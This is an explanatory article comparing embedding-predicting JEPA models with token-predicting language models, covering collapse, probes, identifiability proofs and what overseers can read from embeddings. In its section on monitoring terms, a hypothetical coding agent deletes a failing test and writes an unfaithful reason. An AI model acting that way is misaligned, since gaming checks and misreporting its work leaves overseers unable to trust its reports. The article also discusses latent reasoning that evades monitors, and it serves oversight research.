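# Interpreting and Monitoring Models That Predict Embeddings, Compared With Models That Predict Tokens

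## How embedding prediction differs from token prediction

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, work with tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Developers train them to predict the next token of a text, and they answer in text. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, instead takes an input with a part missing, such as a video with some regions blanked out, and predicts an embedding of the missing part. An embedding is a vector of numbers that a neural network uses to represent something. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, proposed the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Research groups have since built JEPAs for images, video, audio and robot control.

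A person overseeing a model can read a sentence and object to it, but needs a tool to interpret a vector of 1,408 decimal numbers. Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search that text for signs of trouble, whereas a JEPA writes no text. It is still unclear how much easier this makes language models to oversee, because they also compute in vectors between one token and the next, the reasoning they write may not match the computation behind the answer, and some do part of their reasoning without writing it down.

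### Next-token prediction

Software first splits the text so far, the context c, into tokens. The network turns the context into a vector h(c). It also stores one vector w_v for every item v in the vocabulary, and it scores each item by the inner product of h(c) and w_v, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

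p(v | c) = exp⟨h(c), w_v⟩ / Σ_u exp⟨h(c), w_u⟩

During training, the loss is −log p(y | c), where c is the context and y is the actual next token in the training text. Suppose the context is "The ball rolled behind the" and the model gives "box" a probability of 0.6 and "sofa" 0.3. The loss is about 0.51 if the next token is "box" and about 1.20 if it is "sofa". Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss over a very large amount of text.

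To generate text, software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. Each pass produces a token that a person can read, along with the alternatives and their probabilities.

The loop also lets the model store intermediate results. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that one pass through the network can carry a calculation only so far, so models write partial results in a "scratchpad", known as the chain of thought, and read them back as input for the next step.

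### Predicting an embedding

A JEPA has two main parts: an encoder, which turns input into embeddings, and a predictor, which works out the missing embeddings from the available ones. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, builds one from scratch as a teaching exercise. For an image or a video, one round of training goes like this:

1. Software cuts the input y into patches and removes some of them, which leaves a masked version x.
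2. The encoder f turns the visible patches into embeddings, f(x).
3. The predictor g takes those embeddings, together with markers for the positions of the missing patches, and outputs a predicted embedding ŝ for each missing patch.
4. A second encoder, the target encoder, processes the full input y. Its embedding s at each missing position serves as the correct answer.
5. The loss is the distance between the two, for example ‖ŝ − s‖², the sum of the squared differences. Training changes f and g to make it smaller.

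Litman's example is a picture of a car with the wheels hidden. The predictor can approximate the embedding of the wheels only if the embedding of the hood encodes that the hood belongs to a car. Training therefore pushes the encoder towards features that help predict other parts of the scene.

Two image patches can show the same object and still differ in hundreds of pixels because of lighting or image compression. A model that predicts pixels has to account for all of those differences, but a JEPA's target encoder can leave them out of the embedding that the JEPA predicts. This limits oversight, because no tool can recover from an embedding what the encoder has dropped.

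A JEPA of this kind also predicts a single embedding, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to many possible continuations. Suppose a ball has rolled behind a box and may either come out or stop there. A language model can assign a probability of 0.7 to one continuation and 0.3 to the other. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) shows that under a squared-error loss, the best possible prediction is the average of the candidate embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. That average may fall between the two outcomes and correspond to neither, and a single vector does not show that two outcomes were possible. Some JEPAs use absolute differences instead of squared ones, which makes the best prediction a median in each coordinate, but that is still one point. LeCun's original proposal included an optional extra variable for choosing among several possible futures, but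 the large video models described below do not use it.

### Collapse

In step 4, the correct answers come from a network that changes during training, which allows a shortcut. If the encoder outputs the same vector for every input, the predictor can output that vector too, and the loss is zero even though the embeddings carry no information. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the embeddings vary but only within a small part of the available space.

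Pixel prediction does not have this problem, because the pixels stay what they are whatever the network does. Next-token prediction avoids it as well, and the reason is visible in the formula. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, split the token loss into two terms:

−log p(y | c) = −⟨h(c), w_y⟩ + log Σ_v exp⟨h(c), w_v⟩

The first term rewards a match between the context and the right token. The second penalises giving every token a high score, so giving all tokens the same vector does not reduce the loss. On this analysis, next-token prediction already has the form of a JEPA, with the table of token vectors as its target encoder. The comparison is with JEPAs that match two embeddings directly. The paper's theory does not cover JEPAs with a learned predictor, including world models, which learn to predict how a state changes,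 often given an action.

So the two objectives are mathematically closer than they are usually described. But a language model's predictions are much easier for a person to read, because each row of the model's table belongs to a known word or word fragment. A JEPA's target encoder can output any point in a continuous space, and none of those points has a label.

One common remedy for collapse is to let the target encoder trail behind the main one. Its weights are a moving average of the main encoder's weights. After each step, software sets

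target weights ← τ × target weights + (1 − τ) × encoder weights

With τ = 0.996, the value Dinh and Vo use, the target moves 0.4 percent of the way towards the current encoder. Training also applies a "stop-gradient", which lets the optimiser change the encoder and predictor to match the target, but not the reverse. This works well in practice, but Dinh and Vo point out that it doesn't guarantee informative embeddings, because the loss doesn't require them and a constant vector would still score perfectly. In the LeJEPA paper, Balestriero and LeCun compare designing such safeguards to "a game of Whac-A-Mole".

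LeJEPA replaces the trailing encoder with a regulariser, an extra loss term that pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026) gives the term in compact form. Projecting a batch of embeddings onto a random direction yields one number per example, and a statistical test measures how far those numbers are from a standard bell curve. The regulariser is the average test score over many random directions. An encoder that gives every input the same embedding scores badly because its numbers are all the same. In the paper's small experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, cutting the regulariser's weight from 10 to 0.1 lowered classification accuracy from 90.88 to 27.20 percent.

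The choice of a Gaussian comes from an argument about linear probes, which are the simplest tool for reading a network's internal states. A researcher freezes the network, collects its embeddings Z for examples with a known property y, such as the position of a ball, and fits weights β that minimise

‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

where λ limits the size of the weights. If the fitted formula predicts the property on new examples, the embeddings carry it in an easily readable form. In the LeJEPA paper, Balestriero and LeCun prove that when the spread is unequal across directions, there is always some property for which the probe has a larger systematic error than it would with equal spread. The probe's estimates also vary more from one training sample to another. If nobody knows in advance what they will want to read out, equal spread is the safest choice.

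Embeddings can satisfy LeJEPA's regulariser without being isotropic. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) confined batches of 256 embeddings with 64 dimensions to a smaller subspace and optimised them to pass LeJEPA's test. Batches that filled only 48 dimensions passed every time, and those that filled only 32 passed 90 percent of the time. Testing more directions did not help detect the problem, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 was enough to detect it in the 48-dimensional case. Because these batches were optimised to pass the test, they don't show what training usually produces. But the embeddings of encoders trained with LeJEPA were also far from isotropic.

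Das and Chaudhari also argue that equal spread is the wrong goal. It is safest in the worst case but not necessarily best for the properties people care about, and the prediction loss itself favours shorter vectors for ambiguous images. Their looser regulariser lets length depend on direction. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs, and its final accuracy was 1.8 points higher. An embedding's length then works as a confidence score that can flag images from outside the training domain without labels. Arguments that assume perfectly Gaussian embeddings may therefore not hold for real JEPAs.

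Embedding prediction is harder with text than with images. Dinh and Vo trained one JEPA on 100,000 English sentences with short spans of words hidden, and another on 100,000 images under a matching schedule. The image model trained stably, but the text model's embeddings grew increasingly alike. The same thing happened with five different samples of sentences. Many words can fill a gap in a sentence, and training can reduce the error by merging their embeddings. Both models were trained on little data by current standards, so the experiment does not show what would happen at scale.

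Embedding prediction is still possible for text in general. For the 2026 paper, Balestriero and LeCun trained text JEPAs on pairs of captions of the same image, comparing embeddings of whole captions instead of missing words. A few runs collapsed, but none of the longer ones did. The largest model was trained on the texts of 940 million web images. But these models are encoders and do not write text.

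### One clip, three kinds of output

In an example clip of sixteen frames, a red ball rolls in from the left, passes behind a cardboard box and comes out on the right. Blanking out the right-hand side of the last few frames hides the ball's reappearance.

A language model that accepts video would describe what comes next in words, one token at a time: "The ball rolls out from behind the box." Before emitting "rolls", it might have assigned that word a probability of 0.7 and "stays" a probability of 0.2, and anyone with access to these probabilities could see both.

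A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden pixels, so it would return a picture. A viewer could see a red disc to the right of the box, or perhaps a reddish smear if several positions were plausible. The picture would also have to include the grain of the floor. Terver and colleagues treat masked autoencoders, of which VideoMAE is the usual video example, as the main alternative to JEPAs.

A JEPA would return vectors for the blanked-out region. V-JEPA 2, Meta's large video model, cuts a clip into blocks of two frames by 16 × 16 pixels. Sixteen frames at 256 × 256 pixels make 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 blocks, and the largest version of the model represents each block with a vector of 1,408 numbers. It would produce one such vector for each missing block. None of the numbers is labeled "ball" or "right of the box", so a researcher would have to train a probe on other clips, in which the ball's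 position is known, to find out whether the vectors encode that position. They may well do so, since in *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) expect the method to keep predictable details, such as the path of a moving object, and ignore unpredictable ones, such as the exact place of each blade of grass.

### How V-JEPA 2 was trained

V-JEPA 2 follows the five steps above, using the trailing target encoder and the stop-gradient to protect against collapse. The loss is the sum of absolute differences between predicted and target embeddings, computed only over the missing blocks. The encoder and predictor are both transformers, which language models also use, so architecture does not distinguish the two kinds of model.

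Assran and colleagues assembled 22 million samples from over a million hours of video and a million still images, each repeated to make a motionless clip. The videos came from YouTube, instructional recordings and two smaller collections of human actions. YouTube clips made up 19 million of the samples but under a fifth of those drawn during training, because the researchers set the sampling rates by hand. They also filtered the YouTube clips by similarity to established video datasets. They used no captions or other text in training.

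The largest encoder has about a billion parameters and was trained for 252,000 steps. It saw 16-frame clips at 256 by 256 pixels until the last 12,000 steps, when the researchers switched to 64 frames at 384 by 384. Training on full-size clips from the start would have taken a single graphics processor roughly 60 years, and the gradual schedule cut that by a factor of 8.4. Compared with a 300-million-parameter model trained on 2 million videos, the changes together raised average accuracy on six classification tasks by 4 points, to 88.2 percent. In a second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and used under 62 hours of robot video to train V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model for planning robot movements.

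A successor, *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, March 2026), scaled up to 2 billion parameters and extended the loss to the visible blocks as well as the missing ones.

### Hybrids

Some models combine both objectives. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, start from an ordinary language model and train it on pairs of texts that express the same thing in two ways, such as a description in English and the matching piece of code. The loss is

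next-token loss + λ × d(Pred(Enc(Text)), Enc(Code))

The first part preserves the model's ability to write. The second trains it to bring the predicted embedding of the code closer to the actual embedding, where d measures the distance between them and λ sets the weight of this part. The language model serves as both encoder and predictor. Its internal state at the last token is the embedding, and it uses a few extra marker tokens at the end of the description to compute the prediction.

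Huang and colleagues tested this by training a one-billion-parameter Llama model to turn English descriptions into regular expressions. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 51.95 percent accuracy and LLM-JEPA reached 71.10 percent. The next-token loss was about the same in both runs. The embedding loss fell only when the model was trained on it, so next-token prediction does not bring the two embeddings together by itself.

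Little changes for an overseer, because the extra computation takes place only in training and the finished model writes text like any other. Similar hybrids include *DLLM-JEPA* (2026), for language models that fill in masked text, and *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026), which reuses stored training pairs. VL-JEPA differs more from the usual language model. It predicts the embedding of a text answer and turns it into words only when someone needs them.

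### Where readable content can be missing

When people say a model "thinks in vectors," they often combine three questions that are better asked separately: what the model learns to predict, whether it writes its intermediate reasoning in words, and whether a person can read its final output.

| Model | Training target | Intermediate reasoning | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard language model | Tokens | Text, if it writes a chain of thought | Text |
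| Language model with latent reasoning | Tokens | Vectors | Text |
| Video JEPA, such as V-JEPA 2 | Embeddings | Vectors | Embeddings |
| LLM-JEPA | Tokens and embeddings | Text, if it writes a chain of thought | Text |

Latent reasoning, sometimes called neuralese, is intermediate reasoning done in vectors instead of written tokens. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) describes a method called Coconut, in which the model feeds its last internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Such a model still trains on tokens and answers in text, but it doesn't write out the steps in between. How to monitor this kind of reasoning became a practical question in September 2026, when Hashim relayed a report that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor.

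A model trained to predict embeddings can also be part of a system with readable output. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's video encoder, which had learned only by predicting embeddings, to a language model that then answered questions about videos in ordinary sentences. An argument about one column of the table therefore does not apply to the others. In particular, we can learn little about JEPAs from evidence about chains of thought, because JEPAs don't produce them.

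### Interpretability, monitoring and related terms

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal states represent and how they lead to its output. Monitoring means watching a model in use to catch behaviour its operators do not want. The monitor may be a person, another model or a simple statistical test. A readout is any method that turns internal states into words, images or symbols for a person to inspect.

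Three other terms apply mainly to written reasoning and are easy to confuse. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug but instead deletes the test that reveals it.

- Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning trace. "The test keeps failing, so I will delete it" is legible. A string of private abbreviations is not.
- Faithfulness is whether the trace reflects the computation that produced the result. If the agent writes "this test is out of date" when that played no part in the deletion, the trace is perfectly legible and unfaithful.
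- Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a given behaviour from what it is allowed to see. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 such deletions and rarely flags honest work, monitorability for this behaviour is high.

A model does not have to produce words to be monitorable. A monitor that works on vectors can in principle do better than one that reads a misleading explanation, and even a JEPA with no legible trace could be monitorable if the probes and other readouts are good enough.

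A linear probe finds only what a weighted sum can extract. Mur-Labadia and colleagues used one on V-JEPA 2 to mark out the objects in a scene, and it scored only 22.2 out of 100 for overlap with the correct regions. When they extended the training loss to the visible blocks, the score rose to about 34. Both versions predict embeddings, so how much a probe can read depends on the details of the training as well as on the general type of model. Assran and colleagues mostly used a four-layer "attentive" probe, which can find more than a linear one. But a stronger probe may compute part of the answer itself, which makes its success weaker evidence of what the embeddings contain.

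A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. The embedding may contain the ball's position without it affecting the prediction. Researchers test this by steering, which means changing the internal state along a chosen direction, such as the one a probe associates with "further to the right", and checking whether the output changes as expected.

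## Mathematical results on what embeddings recover

The JEPA loss uses no labels for positions, speeds or objects, so it is not obvious why an encoder would store them in a form that a linear probe can read. Since 2024, several groups have proved that encoders recover such variables under certain conditions. The proofs assume idealised worlds, so their value to an overseer depends on how closely real video and text match those assumptions.

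### A world that LeJEPA recovers

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, describe the world by N hidden variables z, such as position, speed and lighting. An unknown process g turns them into an observation x = g(z), for example by rendering a scene as an image. The encoder f then turns the image into an embedding, and h(z) = f(g(z)) is the whole route from the variables to the embedding. Training uses pairs of related observations, such as two frames of a video, which come from states z and z′. The paper makes three assumptions about these states:

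- The variables are independent of one another, and each changes independently of the rest.
- They have the same distribution in both observations of a pair.
- Each new value is a function of the old value plus independent random noise.

For the main theorem, each variable must also follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and change by the rule

z′ = r z + √(1 − r²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and r is the correlation between successive values. With r = 0.9, a variable that now stands at 2.0 has an expected next value of 1.8, and the noise typically moves it by about 0.44 in either direction.

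LeJEPA minimises the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², and the theorem assumes that its regulariser makes the embeddings exactly Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that this loss cannot fall below 2(1 − r)N, and that it reaches that value only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The best encoder therefore recovers the variables up to this rotation or reflection, however g has scrambled them. This is a case of linear identifiability, which means that the embedding equals the true variables up to a linear map. They checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, assuming some standard lemmas from the literature.

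They also prove a converse, that among worlds satisfying the three assumptions, only those with Gaussian variables guarantee that every optimal embedding is linear. In the non-Gaussian worlds, the most predictable feature of a single variable still increases with the variable, but on a distorted scale. A probe could then recover the correct order of the values but distort the distances between them.

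### Why linear features give the lowest loss

Because the embeddings have a fixed spread, bringing h(z) and h(z′) closer together is the same as raising the correlation between them. Any feature of a Gaussian variable splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If the variable itself has a correlation of r across the pair, the part of degree d has a correlation of r^d, so higher-degree parts are harder to predict. For example, if the position p of a ball has r = 0.9, its standardised square (p² − 1)/√2 has a correlation of 0.81 and the cubic feature has a correlation of 0.729.

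Suppose an encoder stores a feature whose variance is 80 percent linear and 20 percent quadratic. Its correlation is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, which gives a loss of 2(1 − 0.882) = 0.236. A purely linear feature would have a loss of only 0.2, so training favours the linear feature.

Real training stops short of the optimum, and the paper bounds the resulting error. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum for embeddings of the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the embeddings are from equal, uncorrelated spread. Then, for some rotation Q,

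average of ‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2r(1 − r))

In the example, δ = 0.036 and ε = 0, so D = 0.2 and the error is at most 0.24. The actual error is about 0.21. The guarantee weakens gradually as training falls short, but this version also assumes a Gaussian world.

### What "up to a rotation" costs an interpreter

Take a world with two standardised variables, position p and speed v. An optimal encoder may store them as

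a = (p + v)/√2 and b = (p − v)/√2

If the position p is 1.0 and the speed v is 0.2, the embedding (a, b) is roughly (0.85, 0.57). Both values can be recovered from it, because (a + b)/√2 equals the position and (a − b)/√2 equals the speed. A linear probe trained on clips with known positions and speeds will learn those weights.

Without labels, though, we can't tell what either coordinate represents. A high value of a may mean that the ball is far to the right, moving fast, or a bit of both. Every other rotation has the same loss and produces the same Gaussian cloud, so no statistic of the embeddings alone can identify the rotation that separates position from speed. This also complicates steering, because raising a by 1 raises both position and speed by 0.71. Changing only the position requires moving both coordinates in the right proportion.

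An overseer therefore has to think of a property in advance and collect labelled examples of it. The agent itself can plan in the rotated coordinates even if no person can name them. Klindt and colleagues prove that when the cost of a plan does not change under rotation, as with the distance to a goal, planning in those coordinates gives the same actions at the same cost as planning with the true variables.

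### Tests of the recovery theorem

In synthetic tests, Klindt and colleagues scrambled up to 4,096 Gaussian variables with a nonlinear network and measured R², the share of the variables' variance that a linear readout explains. LeJEPA scored above 0.999 for up to 2,048 variables. For 4,096 variables, it scored 0.663 with training batches of 256 examples and 0.9994 with batches of 1,024. When they varied the shape of the distribution from heavy-tailed to flat, recovery was best for the Gaussian, as the converse predicts.

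The experiments also included embeddings with fewer than eight dimensions, too few for the eight true variables. The encoder kept as many variables as it had dimensions and recovered the rest poorly. Which variables it keeps is an open question. For an overseer, losing some variables is worse than recovering all eight slightly less precisely, because a probe for a missing variable will fail no matter how many labels it is trained on.

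The theorem does not cover a learned predictor, which most JEPAs have. In a test with eight variables, adding a predictor made almost no difference to R², which was 0.989 without a predictor, 0.987 with a linear one and 0.988 with a small neural network.

The true variables behind natural images are unknown, so the researchers trained linear probes to predict human-annotated properties of ImageNet pictures. LeJEPA averaged 67.7 percent balanced accuracy, higher than several other image encoders, including two trained on far more data. Guessing would score 50 percent on a yes-or-no property, so the linear probes still had trouble recovering much of what people annotated.

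Real video violates most of the theorem's assumptions. Objects collide, which makes their movements dependent, and they enter and leave the scene, which changes the number of variables. A single frame of a ball hidden behind a box does not determine where the ball is, so no encoder can recover its position from that frame alone. V-JEPA 2 also trains with a trailing target encoder instead of the Gaussian regulariser. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for V-JEPA 2, and only experiments can show what its embeddings contain.

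### Data from a goal-directed agent

Klindt and colleagues also trained encoders on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. One set of images showed the arm at joint angles drawn from a Gaussian. The other came from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy controlled the arm.

With Gaussian data and r = 0.99, R² was 0.95. With the policy's data, it never exceeded 0.50. However, the 0.50 is the share of the embedding's variance that the joint angles explain linearly, and an overseer needs the reverse, which is how well a probe can read the angles from the embedding. That depended strongly on how many frames separated the two images of a training pair:

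| Frames apart | Correlation of joint 1 | Correlation of joint 2 | R² for reading joint 1 | R² for reading joint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.915 | 0.863 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A probe could read both joints fairly well at eight frames apart, but at two frames apart it could not read the second joint at all.

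The powers of r suggest a reason. At two frames apart, a quadratic feature of joint 1 has a correlation of about 0.999² = 0.998, which is higher than joint 2's 0.996. The encoder can therefore lower its loss by storing this quadratic feature of the slower joint and leaving out the faster one. At 16 frames apart, the quadratic feature's correlation drops to 0.962, just below joint 2's 0.963, and joint 2 becomes readable. This explanation fits only approximately. The angles are not Gaussian, and joint 2 is already readable at eight frames apart, where the same calculation still gives it a lower correlation than the quadratic feature.

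An agent that learns from its own behaviour collects data of this kind because it pursues goals, visits some states far more often than others, and moves some parts of its body faster than others. Its encoder may then lack a variable it would have stored after random exploration, and a monitor built on that variable would not work. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk. Their test used one simulated arm and violated several assumptions at once, so it does not show how much of the loss came from pursuing goals.

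Joint angles also wrap around (359 degrees is next to 1 degree), which a Gaussian variable cannot do. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) covers such cases, including a two-joint arm and an object seen from different directions. It shows that the Gaussian is not always the right target for variables that lie on a circle or a sphere, and that the target distribution should match their geometry. A designer would have to know something about that geometry before training.

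### Recovering individual variables

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove the rotation without labels. The paper gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without touching a nearby knife. If one coordinate of the robot's world model mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife.

Since the Gaussian cloud looks the same after any rotation, the method uses how the observations depend on the variables. Suppose position affects only pixels 1 and 2, and colour affects only pixels 3 and 4. A table of which variable affects which pixel then has four active entries. If the encoder mixes position and colour equally, each coordinate affects all four pixels and the table has eight. The true variables give the sparsest table, and DSReg looks for it as follows:

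1. Train LeJEPA, freeze it, and rescale the embeddings so that they have equal spread in every direction.
2. Pick a number of embeddings as anchors. Around each, fit a local regression that predicts the observation from the embedding, which yields a matrix of coefficients B.
3. Find the rotation R that minimises the average sum of absolute values in BRᵀ. This sum stands in for the number of active entries, which is hard to minimise directly.

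Zheng and colleagues prove that the sparsest solution recovers each variable separately, except for its sign and its place in the order. The proof relies on the linear recovery that LeJEPA provides in a Gaussian world, plus two assumptions. "Structural Diversity" requires that no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities. The sets may overlap, so lighting may affect every pixel while a cup's position affects only some. "Functional no-cancellation" requires that the effects of different variables on one observed quantity do not cancel in any fixed proportion.

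Position and speed can violate the no-cancellation assumption. Suppose the observation is a two-frame clip in which, in suitable units, the first frame depends on p and the second on p + v. Position affects both frames and speed affects only the second, so the two variables satisfy Structural Diversity. But in the rotated coordinates, a affects both frames and b affects only the first. If the frames have equally many active pixels, both tables are equally sparse, so sparsity can't be used to distinguish speed from a mixture of position and speed. Zheng and colleagues show that such cancellations are rare among randomly chosen observation processes, but the process that produces a video of a moving object is not chosen at random.

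In experiments, the method worked where its assumptions held. It recovered nearly all variables in synthetic worlds. When two variables affected the same quantities, it separated the two from the other variables but not from each other. On encoders trained from images, it matched a rotation fitted with the true labels. It also improved results on all six tests of modules that act through a few coordinates, including one that detects surprising changes of state. All the data were simulated or rendered, and no one has tried the method on a physical robot.

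DSReg helps when a person or a monitor watches or changes one coordinate at a time. Someone still has to work out what each coordinate represents, but that takes far less work when each represents one thing. A linear probe gains nothing from DSReg, because it could already undo the rotation.

Giving a JEPA the agent's actions as input may be another way to recover the individual variables. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves that such models can recover them if the actions change the dynamics in sufficiently varied ways, although the order of the variables is unknown and each may be on its own distorted scale. An agent with a narrow routine might not act in sufficiently varied ways.

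### When separately trained encoders agree

If a video encoder and a text encoder represented the world in the same way, a person could use the text encoder to interpret the video encoder. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation as they grow. Balestriero and LeCun prove a version of this for JEPAs in their October 2026 paper.

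In this setting, images and texts represent states of the same world, and one encoder trains only on images while the other trains only on texts. Training uses "positive pairs", inputs whose embeddings the loss pulls together. If the image pairs and the text pairs connect the same states of the world, and each encoder's optimal solution is unique up to a rotation, then the two encoders learn the same embedding up to a rotation. This follows because an image and a caption are only different ways of writing down the state, so both encoders are solving the same problem. In the ideal case, k matched examples are enough to find the rotation between two k-dimensional embeddings.

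The theorem depends on how the training pairs are chosen. Two captions that different people wrote for one photograph share the scene but not the wording, and the paper calls such pairs "good views". Two masked copies of one caption also share the wording, so they are "bad views". An encoder trained on bad views may use some dimensions to encode wording, and no rotation can match those dimensions to anything in an image. Wording and camera angle are a nuisance only when the goal is to match text embeddings to image embeddings. A robot has to track its camera angle, and an overseer may care how something was phrased.

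Balestriero and LeCun trained the same small text encoder on Flickr captions in three ways and compared each version with DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta. They fitted one rotation on about 1,000 image-caption pairs, then searched 1,000 captions for the one that matched each test image. The matching caption ranked first for 24.6 percent of images with the good-view JEPA, 13.3 percent with the bad-view JEPA, and 11.8 percent with next-token prediction.

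A larger comparison used 1,024 pairs of images and captions, and measured the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that were the same in a text model as in DINOv2, an image model. A good-view JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts of web images, scored 0.184. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. Both scores are well above chance, which is about 0.01, but even the better model shares fewer than two neighbours in ten with DINOv2. In one of the Flickr experiments, after the best rotation, the image and text embeddings had a correlation of 0.70 along the leading direction of the text embedding but only about 0.1 by the sixtieth, so the agreement is mostly confined to the main features of a scene.

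No experiment in the paper meets the theorem's conditions exactly. Captions describe only part of an image, and DINOv2 was trained on crops of single photographs, which are bad views. For the web images, a model with access to the images wrote two of the three texts for each image. In a smaller run, replacing those two texts with paraphrases from a text-only model lowered the overlap score from 0.107 to 0.060. V-JEPA 2 is also far from meeting the theorem's conditions, because its pairs are parts of the same clip and it uses a learned predictor.

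In a follow-up paper, *Platonic Reasoning*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove that a text encoder can match only the part of an image embedding that the text predicts. If the captions in a dataset name shapes but never colours, adding more matched pairs will not align the part of the embedding that stores colour. Even for the rest of the embedding, a rotation is then no longer enough, and the best readout is a more general linear map. The limit applies to comparisons with text, so a probe trained on colour labels could still find the colour, but people may not think to label properties they rarely write about.

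### Next-token prediction as a JEPA with bad views

The October paper also applies this reasoning to language models. When the next-token loss is written as a JEPA loss, each positive pair is the beginning of a document and the token that follows. Both come from the same author and share a style, so Balestriero and LeCun classify them as bad views. They expected language models to use dimensions to encode wording and to align less well with images. Their result on bad views does not prove this, because it assumes a single encoder and next-token prediction has two.

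Each Flickr image has five captions in different words, so the researchers could estimate what fraction of each embedding's 32 leading directions the scene explains, as opposed to the choice of caption. The fraction was 0.804 for the good-view JEPA, 0.655 for the bad-view JEPA and 0.608 for next-token prediction. Training a next-token model on two captions of the same image in sequence barely changed its overlap with an image encoder, from 0.042 to 0.043. On web text, a good-view JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to reach about the same alignment as next-token prediction after 900 million.

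The analysis also shows that next-token prediction determines a model's internal vectors only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it. Linear probes can correct for this just as they can for a rotation. Distances are less reliable, since state A could be closer to B than to C in one language model and closer to C in another that is equally good.

These results show that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to match images. Language models' final vectors still connect to a table of known words, so the results do not mean that these models are harder to oversee in general. The comparison favoured the JEPA somewhat, because the researchers tuned training settings only for the good-view version.

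### Features that embedding prediction favours or drops

A JEPA can leave out details that a masked autoencoder has to reconstruct. *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* (Littwin, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) works out the consequences in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The encoder is a stack of L linear layers, and the JEPA uses a stop-gradient, as V-JEPA 2 does.

Two numbers describe each feature of the input. The covariance measures how strongly the feature varies together between the visible part and the target. The regression coefficient ρ is that covariance divided by the feature's variance in the visible part, so noise lowers it. At the end of training, the encoder gives the feature a weight of

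ρ^L in the JEPA, and ρ^(L/(L+1)) in the masked autoencoder

With five layers, a clean feature (ρ = 0.9) ends up with a weight of 0.59 in the JEPA and 0.92 in the autoencoder. A noisy feature (ρ = 0.3) ends up with a weight of 0.002 in the JEPA and 0.37 in the autoencoder, so the JEPA has nearly deleted it. This effect grows with depth.

The two models also learn features in different orders. The autoencoder learns features with high covariance first, even if they are noisy. In a JEPA, the order also depends on the regression coefficient, which reversed it completely in one simulation. If training stops early, the two models can end up with almost entirely different features.

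This tendency helps an interpreter, because an embedding without pixel noise has fewer irrelevant directions to sort through. But "noisy" here means hard to predict, and features that are hard to predict can still be important. A warning light that flickers irregularly would have a low regression coefficient, while a logo that stays in the corner of every frame would have a high one. Littwin and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may explain why JEPAs are vulnerable to slow or spurious features. An overseer who wants to detect rare, sudden events might find more of them in a model that predicts pixels.

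*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses the start of training, also in a linear model. Each direction grows out of the collapsed state only if its "drive" exceeds its "decay". The ratio of drive to decay is the product of two factors: how well the visible part of the input predicts the full input along that direction, and how well the predictor is set up to pass it on. If the predictor's factor is 2, a direction with a predictability of 0.8 has a ratio of 1.6 and grows, while one with 0.4 has a ratio of 0.8 and shrinks towards zero. The growing part of the encoder can use at most as many dimensions as there are directions with a ratio above 1. Experiments on tabular data showed the predicted boundary between learning and collapse in more than 800 training configurations.

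Both analyses assume linear encoders and data whose features separate neatly. Littwin and colleagues expect real data to deviate significantly from the second assumption. Video encoders are nonlinear, and an irregular light may be predictable from something else in the scene. LeJEPA's regulariser also counteracts the shrinking of individual directions, but an embedding with too few dimensions must still omit some information.

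## Probing comparisons of embedding-predicting and pixel-predicting video models

The recovery theorems do not cover models like V-JEPA 2, so researchers have to measure what such a model stores. They usually compare it with VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder that predicts missing pixels instead of embeddings. If a probe can recover more information from one model than from the other, the training target is rarely the only possible reason, because the public versions also differ in training videos, clip length and resolution.

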